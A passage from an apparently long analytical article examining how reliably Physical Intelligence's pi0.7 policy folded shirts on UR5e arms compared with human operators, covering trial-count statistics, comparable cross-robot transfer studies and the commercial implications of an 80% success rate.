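| 10 | 8 | 85.0% | No | 49–94% |
| 15 | 12 | 85.6% | Yes | 55–93% |
| 20 | 16 | 85.8% | No | 58–92% |
| 25 | 20 | 85.3% | No | 61–91% |
| 30 | 24 | 85.6% | Yes | 63–90% |

The smallest trial counts that fit the results are 15 and 30. π0.7 would have failed three of 15 trials and earned five points in those failures, or failed six of 30 and earned ten.

The same arithmetic shows a small discrepancy in the human results. Thirty trials can give a success rate of 80.0% or 83.3%, but not 80.6%. They can't give 90.9% progress either, as the nearest possible values are 90.6% and 91.1%. Thirty-one trials fit both figures, with 25 successes and 169 of 186 points, so perhaps one operator made a fourth attempt. One extra trial hardly affects the comparison, but it is a reason not to attach any meaning to the 0.6-point difference in success.

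The last column of the table shows how much chance could have affected the result. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run will sometimes manage 10 out of 15 and sometimes 14. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. The table uses the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies, uses for its own sets of ten trials:

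[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 successes in 15 trials, the formula gives (0.928 ± 0.240) / 1.256, or 55% to 93%. The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 45%.

The operators' 25 successes in 31 trials give an interval of 64% to 91%, which overlaps heavily with π0.7's. But *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, warns that two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. An interval for the difference itself is a better basis for comparison. If π0.7 made 30 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 21 percentage points below the operators' to 19 above. If it made 15, the range is about 28 below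 to 21 above.

The 5.3-point gap in task progress could also easily be due to chance. Even with 30 attempts by π0.7, its standard error is at least 6 points. If the gap is real, detecting it reliably would take more than 300 attempts on each side.

### Thirty trials from ten people

These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume independent trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may be correlated if they share an operator or a set-up, and here each operator contributed about three trials.

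The six failures could have come from six operators who each failed once, or from two who failed every time. The success rate is the same either way, but the first pattern would suggest that the task is slightly unreliable for everybody, and the second that most experts find it easy and a few can't do it. If every operator either always succeeded or always failed, the 30 trials would give no more information than ten, and the interval would widen to roughly 49% to 94%. Publishing each operator's results would show which case is closer to the truth.

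The company also doesn't say how many different shirts it used, or whether π0.7 had seen them during training on the light robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends that tests on unfamiliar objects count the objects rather than the trials. It suggests 20 objects with five trials each for a first look, and 93 objects to estimate the average success rate to within 10 percentage points. Thirty folds of one soft cotton T-shirt would be good evidence of how well the robot folds that shirt, but much weaker evidence of how well it folds a stiff one or one two sizes larger.

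### What the operators' score represents

The operators were experts at steering robots but new to this task, so their 80.6% is not the best that people can do with the UR5e pair.

Each operator was new to folding shirts with these arms only on the first attempt. By the third, an operator had folded two shirts and might have worked out how to approach the hem. π0.7 couldn't learn between attempts, because its weights stay fixed and its memory covers only the last few seconds. If the operators improved, their success rate on the first attempt alone was below 80.6%, and π0.7 may have done better than they did on that attempt. But after only two shirts, they may already have been better than π0.7. The company published only combined scores for all the attempts, so we can't tell whether the operators improved.

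Operators with a day's practice would probably do even better. The company could have tested this by having the same ten people practise for several hours and then repeat the test. If they still failed on one shirt in five, the arms and grippers would be the likely cause, and π0.7 would be close to the limit of its hardware. If their success rate rose to 95%, a better policy could do much better than π0.7 on the same hardware.

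Folding by remote control is also much harder than folding by hand. An operator works with two stiff fingers on each arm and can't feel the cloth unless the controls feed forces back. Most adults can fold a flat T-shirt by hand in a few seconds and almost never fail.

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, gives a sense of this handicap for a different job, moving objects one at a time from one bin to another. The robot was a single Franka arm with a Robotiq gripper. *Introducing PhAIL*, the launch post for the same benchmark, lists the speeds:

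| Who or what moved the objects | Items per hour |
|---|---|
| A person, by hand | 1,331 |
| A person, steering the robot | 330 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned for the job | 64 |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned for the job | 60 |

People worked about a quarter as fast through the robot as by hand, so a policy could match the operators' speed and still be much slower than a person working by hand. π0.5 was well short of the operators' speed. These figures are for an older model and an easier kind of movement, so they don't predict how fast π0.7 folds. They do show that "human performance" can mean very different speeds, depending on whether people work by hand or through a robot.

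The company's comparison leaves out speed. π0.7 and the operators had the same time limit, but the company doesn't report what it was or how long the folds took. The operators were told to aim for success, so they had no reason to hurry. The success rates don't show whether π0.7 folded faster or slower than they did.

The small test suggests only that π0.7 folded shirts about as reliably on its first attempts with these arms as experienced operators did on theirs. That is still impressive, because the operators could draw on a lifetime of handling clothes and hundreds of hours with robots, and they understood that they were now steering longer and heavier arms.

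### Who judged the shirts?

The quality score involves judgement, so a scorer who knows whether a person or the model folded a shirt might favour one of them without meaning to. Physical Intelligence says it used the same criteria for both, but doesn't say who did the scoring or whether they knew who had folded each shirt. It would be easy to hide this from the scorer by photographing every finished shirt and having someone rate the pictures in random order.

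Ordinary scoring mistakes are probably a smaller problem. The Toyota team rechecked about 27% of its nearly 2,700 real-robot trials and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success rate and 6.25% in the answers to individual questions on its scoring sheets. An error rate of 2.31% would affect less than one shirt on average in 30 folding trials. However, that team had different tasks and criteria, and graders may find it harder to agree on a rating from 0 to 3 than on whether an object ended up in a bin.

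The physical set-up can matter more. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, putting the camera and the target bin on opposite sides lowered one model's completion rate by 22 points. Arkhangelskiy recommends alternating the competitors at random on the same equipment in the same session. In the folding comparison, π0.7 would fold one shirt and an operator would fold the next, without anyone moving the table or the cameras. Physical Intelligence kept the starting state of the shirt the same, but doesn't say whether it alternated the trials.

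### How many trials would show that they are equal?

A test with too few trials can miss a real difference. With three trials each, almost any two robots would look equal. To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide how large a difference they would tolerate, then run enough trials to rule out anything larger.

Suppose that π0.7 and the operators both really succeed 80% of the time, and that the aim is to show that they differ by less than 10 points. The number of trials needed on each side is roughly

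n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where p is the shared success rate and d is the tolerated difference. The usual values are z₁ = 1.645, which limits the risk of wrongly declaring two unequal rates equal to 5%, and z₂ = 1.282, which gives an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the rates really are equal. The result is 0.32 × 8.57 / 0.01, or about 275 trials on each side. A tolerance of 5 points needs about 1,100, and even a tolerance of 20 points needs about 70. The folding study had roughly 30 human trials and perhaps as few as 15 by the robot.

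Recent work on robot testing gives similar numbers for related aims. Some of the estimates below use matched pairs, in which two policies start from the same arrangement and the test measures how often only one succeeds.

| Aim | Trials needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one success rate to within 10 points | About 100 | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
| Estimate one success rate to within 5 points | About 380 | Arkhangelskiy |
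| Detect a difference of 20 points | 57 matched pairs | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
| Tell a 60% success rate from 70% | About 356 per policy | *Physical AI* |
| Detect a difference of 5 points | 600 to 1,500 matched pairs | Arkhangelskiy |

*RoboLab* (2026), the paper behind the simulated benchmark, gives a more lenient recommendation of at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences smaller than 10 points. That seems optimistic, because with 100 trials each of the two rates can be uncertain by about 10 points either way.

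Physical Intelligence's test was not unusually small for the field. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on robot policies, including those on π0, π0.5 and the practised version of π0.6, and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None of the 13 reported confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. The folding study went further than many others by including human operators, and the number of trials they performed, about 30, was above that typical range.

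Small samples also affect the comparison between π0.7 and its predecessors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an example in which two policies are 18 points apart after 20 trials each, but there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring one is actually better. The improvement over π0.5 and π0.6 may well be too large for small samples to explain, but the benefit of the generated images is harder to judge without the number of trials.

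Researchers can learn more from each trial by scoring task progress instead of recording only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that this distinguished competing policies faster. Its method checks the evidence after each trial and stops once the answer is clear, which took up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed batch. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites one case in which a graded score established a difference in 18 trials, compared with 80 using only success or failure. The reductions are largest when one policy is clearly better, so they would help less in showing that π0.7 and the operators are equal.

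The company already has a six-point score for every shirt. Publishing the individual scores, with the operator and time for each attempt, would take almost no extra work and would let outsiders examine the failures and check whether the operators improved. A full test of whether the model matches the operators to within 10 percentage points would take about 550 folds. At five minutes each, including flattening the next shirt, this would take one robot about 46 hours, a little over one working week.

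## Other tests of moving skills between robots

Folding was the hardest of the transfers that Physical Intelligence tried with π0.7. The company also tested four simpler jobs, each on a robot with no training data for that job, and ran π0.5 and π0.6 on the same jobs. The older models performed adequately when the robots were fairly similar but fell behind π0.7 as the differences between the robots' bodies grew.

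### Four simpler jobs

The table runs from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Job | Source | Target | π0.5 | π0.6 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types of robot | Light two-armed robot | Good | Good | Good |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack | UR5e pair | Light two-armed robot | Very poor | Good | Good |
| Organising food containers | UR5e pair | Light two-armed robot | Very poor | Good | Good |
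| Putting two shirts in a grocery bag | Light two-armed robot | Single UR5e | Far behind | Far behind | Best |

To set the table, the robot takes a placemat, a cup, plates, a napkin and cutlery from a bin and lays them out. Each item in a sensible place earns a point, and a badly wrong placement can lose one. The training data included demonstrations from mobile, stationary and one-armed robots, so a model could learn what those demonstrations had in common, such as where the napkin goes. Even π0.5 did well, so this task does not distinguish π0.7 from its predecessors.

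The backpack and container tasks are harder to transfer because the recorded data for them came from only one kind of robot. π0.6 did both without episode metadata or subgoal images in its prompt. The metadata and images may have helped with folding, but moderate transfer evidently didn't require them.

These two jobs also move skills in the easier direction, from the UR5e pair to the light robot. A large fraction of the company's data comes from arms like the light robot's, so π0.7 was already well trained on such arms and only had to learn the job from the UR5e pair. The folding trials moved a skill in the opposite direction, from the light robot to the UR5e pair.

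Another test transfers shirt bagging from the light robot to a single-arm UR5e. For each shirt, the robot earns one point for picking it up and another for getting it completely inside the bag. Operators of the light robot used one of its arms to hold the bag open and the other to push the shirt in, because that robot is too short to do it any other way. On the UR5e, π0.7 picked up each shirt and lowered it into the bag.

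Physical Intelligence presents this as a new strategy that the model discovered. The strategy was partly forced, since a robot with one arm can't hold a bag open and fill it at the same time. The model still had to avoid copying the light robot's second arm, which would have pushed the shirt against a bag that nothing was holding. But a single UR5e also picks things up and drops them into a container when it clears a table, which it had already done with π0. As with the vertical grip on cloth, π0.7 may have reused a behavior it had already learned for those arms.

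The UR5e pair would be a better robot for testing whether π0.7 selects a method that suits the robot's height, because it is tall enough for the one-armed method and also has a second arm that could hold the bag. If π0.7 left that arm idle, it would have selected the method that suits a tall robot even though it could have used both arms.

The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the robots involved. A pouch keeps its shape better than a shirt, and a backpack stays open more easily than a paper bag. π0.5 and π0.6 might therefore have done worse at shirt bagging even on the light robot. Comparing each model's scores on the source and target robots would show how much its performance dropped when the robot changed.

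### Pooling data from many robots

The simplest way to transfer skills between robots is to train a single network on recordings from many of them, so that it learns what the recordings have in common. Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that many labs assembled in 2023, let researchers try this without owning all the robots. π0.7 uses the same approach with far more data and a more detailed prompt.

Recording new jobs and new rooms is much easier than recording new bodies, since each new body means another robot. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAP* that even Open X-Embodiment covers only a few dozen types of robot. They ran five publicly available VLAs, including two versions of π0.5, on three robots that the models had not been trained on. All five had a success rate of zero.

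Most of those zeros are weak evidence about transfer, because nearly all of the models also failed on the DROID robot, a widely used Franka set-up. The informative case is a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for that robot. It did as well there as Zha and colleagues' model but failed completely on the other arms. Fine-tuning may have made it more dependent on that robot, but the ordinary π0.5 also scored zero.

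This looks inconsistent with Physical Intelligence's table-setting test, where π0.5 transferred a job successfully. The most likely explanation is that π0.5 had been trained on the target robot in that test, but not on that robot doing that job. Pooled data seems to help much more with moving jobs between robots in the pool than with preparing a model for a robot outside it.

Pooling data also helps more with what a robot sees than with how it has to move. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) tested the two separately in simulated kitchens. Adding more varied camera positions and scenes raised the success rate by an average of 17%, while adding more varied arms and grippers raised it from 42% to 44%. They argue that more variety teaches a network to recognise more situations, but not which movement of one arm corresponds to which movement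 of another.

### Describing movements in words

Zha and colleagues traced the failures on new robots to what the backbone learns to predict. In π0.7, it learns to predict FAST tokens, compressed codes for movements that have no meaning outside robot data. Zha's group developed language-action pre-training (LAP), which replaces such codes with phrases such as "move forward 5 cm" and "tilt forward 45 degrees".

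Software writes the phrases from existing recordings, so nobody has to label the recordings by hand. It adds up the gripper's movement over a chunk, rounds the total to a whole number and fills in a template with a verb, a direction, an amount and a unit. For example, a movement of 48 mm becomes 5 cm. Half of the phrases give directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which.

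A vision-language model already has some grasp of "forward" and "5 cm" from web data, and the phrase describing a movement is the same for every arm. Phrases are too slow and too coarse to control a robot, so LAP uses a separate action expert to do so, as π0.7 does. The phrases affect only what the backbone learns during training.

To isolate their effect, Zha and colleagues trained a copy of π0.5 on the same data with the same network, changing only the phrases back to FAST tokens. They then tested the models on three unfamiliar robots with one arm each:

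- a Franka with a different gripper and wrist camera from those in the training data
- a YAM, which has six joints
- a Kinova, which has seven

Each of the three robots attempted two jobs, 20 times per job. LAP succeeded in more than half of these 120 attempts, about twice the rate of the best alternative. The Franka was a fairly easy test because DROID uses the same arm, but the other two arms were new to the model.

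Using the same kind of command on every robot was not enough to transfer skills well. All the retrained models controlled the gripper's position and tilt, which should mean the same on any arm, but the versions without phrases still did much worse. Similarly, Physical Intelligence found no clear benefit from gripper commands over joint commands in its own transfer tests. What the backbone learned about movement seems to matter more than the format of the final command.

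The jobs included pulling a tissue from a box, pouring from a bowl and putting a flat towel into a basket. To pick up the towel, the robot has to grasp a thin layer of fabric lying on a table, much as π0.7 had to grasp the edge of a shirt. LAP attempted these jobs without data from the target robot, whereas π0.7 had trained on other jobs with the UR5e pair.

LAP could not fold without data from the target robot. Zha and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations from the Franka to fold a towel in half once and put it in a basket. They also fine-tuned it on demonstrations from the YAM arm to hang a roll of tape on a rack. On the tape task, LAP reached about 50% task progress with 20 demonstrations, while the other models needed around two and a half times as many. They have not tested robots with two arms, although the phrases could easily name the left and right arm separately.

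### Recording the same job on two robots

Yang and colleagues changed the data and kept the network the same. They recorded "data analogies", in which two robots do the same job with the same objects in the same places. Software then matches the recordings with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time until corresponding moments, such as the first firm grasp, line up. If one arm takes four seconds to reach a cup and another takes six, the two movements can still be paired.

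Training proceeds as usual, but the data now includes the same scene recorded with two different arms and the movement each arm made. In the simulated kitchens, paired recordings raised the success rate on a new arm or gripper by an average of 23 percentage points over unpaired ones, far more than the two points that extra variety had added.

Starting from π0.5, the researchers moved two skills, putting a pen in a cup and putting a book on a shelf, between different real one-armed robots. They compared training on a mixture of Open X-Embodiment and paired data with training on Open X-Embodiment alone. The mixture improved success by an average of 22.5% according to the paper's abstract, or 25% according to its results section. These tests used only five random starting arrangements, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

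A further experiment comes closer to the folding trials, because the jobs came from an existing dataset, BRIDGE, and the test was on other robots. Policies trained on BRIDGE alone succeeded in 0% of attempts. After the researchers added paired recordings to help the model relate the robots to each other, the results were much better:

| Job | Toy kitchen | Wooden table |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a strawberry in a pot | Up to 75% | Up to 50% |
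| Stacking one block on another | Up to 65% | Up to 40% |

Stacking requires more precision, and it transferred less well in both places. This makes the folding result more surprising, because folding also depends on precise grasps.

It is unclear whether the target robots had demonstrations of the job being tested. In the paper's description of the method, the few target demonstrations come from other jobs or scenes, as for the UR5e pair, but its account of the experiments refers to a few examples of the job itself on the target robot. If the second account is right, the target had up to 50 demonstrations of the job, and the comparison with π0.7 would be much less favourable to the paired data.

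Yang and colleagues call transfer with no data from the target robot "impractically difficult", although LAP had achieved some a month earlier. π0.7 also seems to contradict their finding about variety, because Physical Intelligence doesn't describe any deliberate pairing. Scale could explain this. Yang and colleagues added data from other robots only during fine-tuning, with 50 demonstrations for each robot and job, while π0.7 trained on a vast mixture from the beginning. Such a mixture probably contains many accidental near-pairs, in which different robots did the same job with similar objects.

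Physical Intelligence could test whether pairing also matters at its scale by recording a few container and backpack tasks as matched pairs on the light robot and the two UR5e arms. If it does, folding on the UR5e arms should improve even though they still have no folding data.

The company is well placed to try both methods. Allen Ren, who helped supervise LAP, works there. He and Chelsea Finn, one of Yang's co-authors, worked on π0.7.

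### Learning from video of people

People fold far more laundry than robots do, so video of human hands could supply much more variety than any collection of robot recordings, but it contains no motor commands. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published a study of how transfer from human video to robots emerges as robot models scale up. The company later included first-person video in π0.7's training but has not measured how much it contributed to the UR5e's folding.

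World action models can use such video more directly, because they also learn to predict future images. They can learn how a cup will move from footage of a person lifting it, and which commands produce that movement from robot recordings.

The Chinese company Galaxea released a model of this type, G0.7, on 24 November 2026. *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* (杨, 2026) reports tests in which two of the company's robots picked up and placed objects without further training for the task. The R1 Pro succeeded in 48% of 25 attempts and the R1 Lite in 54% of 50. A version of the model trained without human video succeeded in 12% of attempts on the R1 Lite. If that version also had 50 attempts, the human video raised successes from 6 to 27, far more than chance would explain.

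G0.7 can generate the future images before it moves, or skip them and output the movement directly. It succeeded in 39 of 75 attempts either way, and skipping the images made it more than seven times as fast. For G0.7, the benefit of predicting video seems to come from what the network learns in training. But π0.7 folded better when it received generated images while working, perhaps because the images came from a separate model with its own knowledge.

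G0.7 can also copy a task after watching a person do it, without retraining. In one test, a table held seven objects and three boxes, and only the person's demonstration showed which object to take and where to put it. A robot choosing at random would be right about 5% of the time. G0.7 succeeded in 93.3% of attempts under familiar conditions and 66.7% under unfamiliar ones.

In that test, the robot learns a sorting rule from the person. It already knows how to pick things up, so the result is little evidence of whether it could learn a new way of handling cloth by watching. For long jobs such as folding a delivery box, Galaxea still uses about five hours of demonstrations per job. After that training, the robot folded the box successfully 90% of the time.

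### Google DeepMind's three robots

Seven months before π0.7, Google DeepMind moved skills between robots without training data of the target robot doing the job. Its report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) covers three robots: ALOHA (two light arms at a table), a pair of Franka arms, and Apollo (a humanoid made by Apptronik). The training data included all three, but some jobs had been recorded on only some of them. The researchers tested those jobs on a robot that had no recordings of them.

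| Source | Target | Number of jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka pair | ALOHA | 10 | Hanging headphones on a hook, unplugging a cable |
| ALOHA or Apollo | Franka pair | 11 | Opening a drawer, putting socks in a bag |
| ALOHA | Apollo | 7 | Pushing a door, putting a shirt in a basket |

The ALOHA tasks tested more than whether a skill worked in new surroundings. Almost all of ALOHA's recordings involved objects on a table, while the Franka pair had worked with tools on a vertical panel. To hang up headphones, ALOHA had to lift and place objects in an area that its own data rarely covered.

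The model uses a training recipe that Google DeepMind calls Motion Transfer. The company describes it only in general terms, as a way to align different robots and find what their movements have in common, so outsiders can't compare the mechanism with LAP's phrases or π0.7's prompts. Outsiders can still judge its effects, because the researchers also trained versions of the model on one robot's data alone and on all the data without the recipe.

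Versions trained on a single robot did poorly on the transferred jobs. For ALOHA, which already had plenty of data, adding the other robots' recordings alone seemed to help less, and Motion Transfer made them more useful. The Franka pair had a moderate amount of data and gained from both. Apollo had the least data and gained most from the added recordings, but Motion Transfer made less difference. Google DeepMind suggests that its alignment method works less well when the bodies are very different.

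The single-robot versions are a useful control. Some of the jobs, such as putting a toy in a bag, are easy enough that a robot might manage them with only its own data. If a version trained on one robot fails and the full model succeeds, the other robots' data probably made the difference. The control is less important for folding, because a policy is very unlikely to fold a shirt three times using only what it learned from stacking lids.

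Google DeepMind also alternated the competing models on the same equipment. Some of its task progress scores give a lot of credit for failed attempts. In the ALOHA test, a robot earns 0.9 out of 1 if it picks up a roll of tape and tries to hang it but fails. The researchers therefore also report success rates, which show that the robots completed transferred tasks rather than just starting them.

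### Adapting to a new robot with a little data

In July 2026, Google DeepMind put more emphasis on quick adaptation in its next generation of models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still describes moving skills from one body to another as "incredibly difficult". The smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, uses the previous generation's Motion Transfer techniques and can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

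Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives results for two robots that the model met only in this last stage of training. The figures are success rates with the least and the most data per job:

| Robot | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

With the most data, the new version did more than twice as well as the old one on the Dexmate and eight times as well on the SO101. But it started low on both robots, so most of its final performance depended on data from the robot it was being adapted to. The company also lists tasks unlike those in training and robots with many joints as known weaknesses.

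π0.7 reached 80% on the UR5e pair with no folding data from it at all, but that doesn't make it better at adapting. The UR5e pair had been in its training from the start, whereas the SO101 and Dexmate were new. A fair comparison would give both models the same unfamiliar robot and the same number of demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence has moved in a similar direction. In late October 2026, π0.7 was still the newest numbered model on its list of releases. The company's main news since that model's release was a service that lets outside developers fine-tune its models on their own data.

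Researchers have also reused training from one humanoid robot on another. Humanoid controllers learn, usually in simulation, to follow a given whole-body motion without falling over. *Any2Any* (2026) matches the joints of the old and new robots, then retrains only the parts of the network that deal with forces and weight. It moved controllers to four other humanoids with about 1% of the data and computing needed to train from scratch.

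Zhang, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *X-WBC*, instead trained one controller on several humanoids together, with shared parts for the meaning of a motion and separate parts for how each robot carries it out. Joint training improved how closely the robots followed the motions across nine simulated bodies, and the researchers also tested the controller on four real robots. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Unitree G1 controller to run another humanoid, the Maker L01, which then did household and warehouse jobs while a person controlled it live. The paper presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rates for the transfer.

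These results have limited relevance to laundry. A humanoid controller receives a motion to follow, which software can adapt to a new body in advance, whereas π0.7 had to generate its movements from camera images while the shirt changed shape. The new humanoid can also practise easily in simulation, but cloth is much harder to simulate realistically.

### How the UR5e result compares

The table lists tests of moving manipulation skills from one robot to another. "Target data" means data from the target robot for the tested task.

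| Test | Bodies | Target robot in training? | Most demanding job | Target data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Two light arms to two heavy arms | Yes, on other jobs | Folding a T-shirt | None | 80% success |
| LAP | Various robots to three one-armed robots | No | Picking up a flat towel, pouring | None | Over 50% success on average |
| Data analogies | One-armed robots | Yes, in fine-tuning | Stacking blocks | Unclear, at most 50 demonstrations | Up to 65% success at stacking |
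| *Gemini Robotics 1.5* | Two pairs of arms and a humanoid | Yes, on other jobs | Hanging up objects, unplugging cables | None | Well above single-robot versions |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Various robots to new two-armed robots | Only in the last stage | Not specified for the scores | Up to a few hours | 53.3% and 75.6% success |

LAP is stronger evidence than π0.7 that a model can control a robot it has never trained on. LAP had a lower success rate and did simpler jobs, but its training included no data from the three robots, while π0.7 had already been trained on other jobs with the UR5e pair.

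*Gemini Robotics 1.5* covers the widest difference between bodies. The two folding robots differ greatly in size and weight, but each arm of one has a direct counterpart on the other. Apollo has many more joints, hands with several fingers and a more limited view of its workspace. However, pushing a door or putting a block in a drawer leaves much more room for error than folding a shirt.

Google DeepMind also tested more skills, moving 28 tasks between its three robots, while Physical Intelligence moved six, counting shirts and towels separately. A model can do well on one task because its training data happens to contain what that task needs, so success across many tasks is better evidence of a general ability.

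The UR5e result is strongest on dexterity. No other real-robot test in which the target robot had no data for the job required two arms to make several precise grasps in a row on something that changed shape each time. Unplugging a cable takes precision, but usually only one good grasp. LAP needed demonstrations from the target robot before it could fold a towel once.

π0.7's experiment is also the only one of the five with a comparison to skilled people on the same robot. That gives its 80% a meaning that the other success rates lack. The experiment was weaker on other controls. LAP's researchers changed one part of the training and kept the rest, and Google DeepMind trained versions without the other robots' data, so both can say more about what caused the transfer.

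*FoldNet++* comes closest to combining an unfamiliar robot, as in LAP's tests, with folding, as in π0.7's. Its model could fold T-shirts to some extent on a robot absent from its training. Physical Intelligence could run a similar test by having π0.7 fold the shirt from the UR5e trials on a two-armed robot that has never been in the model's data. The 80% from the UR5e pair would then be a baseline for measuring how much worse the model performs with arms that aren't in its data.

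## What the result means for putting robots to work

Physical Intelligence concludes from the folding trials that operators could record skills on light arms and run them on heavy industrial ones. This saves money only if the transferred skill is reliable enough that people don't spend the saved hours correcting mistakes.

### Recording each job once

Without transfer, every combination of job and robot needs its own demonstrations. A company with 20 jobs and five types of robot would need 100 sets of demonstrations. If skills transferred perfectly, it would need one set for each job and one general set for each type of robot, 25 in total. The count includes the general sets because π0.7 had trained on other jobs with the UR5e pair before it folded a shirt with those arms.

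Suppose a single complex job needs 100 hours of demonstrations. At the North American estimate of $290 per usable hour, recording them on a light robot would cost $29,000 in labour. If an hour on a heavy robot costs twice as much, which is only a guess, recording the job separately on three types of heavy robot would cost $174,000. Recording it once on the light robot and adding ten hours on each heavy one would cost $46,400.

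The saving depends on the number of robot types, since identical robots can all run the same policy. A laundry with fifty identical pairs of arms needs only one set of recordings, and if those arms fold a million towels, even $58,000 spent on demonstrations adds less than 6 cents per towel. Transfer is worth more to a business that often gives its robots new tasks, or to one like Physical Intelligence that supplies models for robots from many manufacturers.

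Folding T-shirts also doesn't require an industrial arm. Companies buy heavy arms largely to lift things that light arms can't, which limits what can be recorded on a light robot. Operators can't use an arm like the PiPER, which carries 1.5 kg, to demonstrate how to handle a 4 kg part. They could practise with a hollow copy, but the recordings wouldn't show how the part's weight affects grip and movement. The folding trials avoided this problem because a shirt is light enough for either robot.

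### Letting the robot practise

A transferred skill can be useful even if it is imperfect, as long as the robot can use it to collect its own training data. For example, the UR5e pair could fold shirts with π0.7, and people could label the attempts and add them to the next round of training. Physical Intelligence says data could be collected this way without teleoperation and suggests reinforcement learning as future work, but it has not reported doing either with folding on these arms.

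A policy's starting success rate strongly affects how many good examples it produces. At five minutes per attempt, 100 attempts take a little over eight hours. In that time, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time produces about 80 good examples, while one that succeeds 5% of the time produces about five. Somebody still has to score the shirts and lay out the next one, unless the robot learns to shake out and flatten the shirt it has just folded, which is a separate and arguably harder skill.

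Some improvements need no new movement data. For long kitchen jobs such as loading an air fryer, the researchers coached π0.7 through each step in words, then used those instructions to train the policy that selects subtasks. The robot then did about as well alone as it had with a coach. Coaching could correct the order of the folds on a pair of UR5e arms, but it probably wouldn't help much if a gripper kept missing the hem.

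The wording of instructions can greatly affect how often a robot succeeds. In a story carried by BusinessGhana, Lucy Shi said that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that half an hour spent refining the explanation raised this to 95%. A robot that fails on its first day may therefore work better with clearer instructions, but a customer who phrases a job badly could get far worse performance than the published results suggest.

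### What 80% means for 100 shirts

A robot with an 80% success rate fails on 20 of every 100 shirts. If it notices every failure, resets the shirt and tries once more with the same chance of success, it fails again on four of those 20.

In general, a success rate of p leaves 100 × (1 − p)² failures after one retry:

| Success rate per attempt | Failures in 100 shirts | Failures after one retry |
|---|---|---|
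| 60% | 40 | 16 |
| 80% | 20 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 |

The calculation is optimistic in several ways, one of which is assuming that the robot notices every failure. If it notices only 70%, it retries 14 of the 20 badly folded shirts and fails on about three of them. The other six go onto the pile as they are, so nearly nine bad shirts remain instead of four. π0.7 may notice major failures more easily than untidy folds, but the folding trials didn't test whether it could judge its own work.

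Resetting after a failure is also difficult, because a failed attempt can leave the shirt twisted or half folded. π0.7's failed attempts scored so low that many of the shirts would have needed spreading out again, and the trials on the UR5e pair didn't test that step.

The second attempt may also be less likely to succeed than the first. Suppose half of 100 shirts are soft cotton, which the robot folds 95% of the time, and half are a slippery fabric, which it folds 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but most of the failures are slippery shirts, and about six shirts remain unfolded after a retry. If the robot always folds 80 of the shirts and can never fold the other 20, retrying doesn't increase the number folded.

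Even a correct count of failures doesn't measure how much time people spend helping the robot. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to spread out and fold a shirt, 10 seconds to lay one flat for the robot, and a minute to find and fix a failed one. Folding 100 shirts by hand takes 33 minutes. With a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, the person spends 17 minutes laying out shirts and 20 minutes fixing failures, for a total of 37 minutes, slightly more than without the robot. If the robot can retry by itself and leaves only four failures, the total drops to 21 minutes. These times are invented, but they show why the need to lay each shirt flat first matters so much commercially.

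Purpose-built folding robots already do much better on narrower jobs. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics that picked white towels from a heap and folded them for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. It succeeded 99.5% of the time at 68% of a worker's speed. In that time it did about as much as a person would in 12 hours. According to heise online, a two-armed folding robot from the Californian company Dyna succeeded more than 99% of the time in internal tests and works up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

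Gobano's robot recognises and corrects its own mistakes, so its 99.5% success rate probably includes towels that took more than one try. π0.7's 80% is for single attempts at folding a shirt. Under the ideal retry conditions, π0.7 would reach 99.2% with three attempts per shirt and 99.8% with four. The difference between 80% and 99.5% therefore exaggerates the gap in folding skill, but it fairly reflects how much more Gobano has demonstrated, since its robot started from a heap and kept going for a whole shift.

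General-purpose robots in unfamiliar places are still far from such rates. When the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds, the robots completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

A buyer also needs to know more than the success rate. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* assesses robots on their reliability, their speed relative to a human, their cost and operating constraints, and how well their skills transfer. The UR5e trials covered reliability and transfer. The version that reached 80% used five H100 chips, four of them for the image generator. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that is $15 an hour for one pair of arms. The image generator runs only about a quarter of the time, so several robots could share it.

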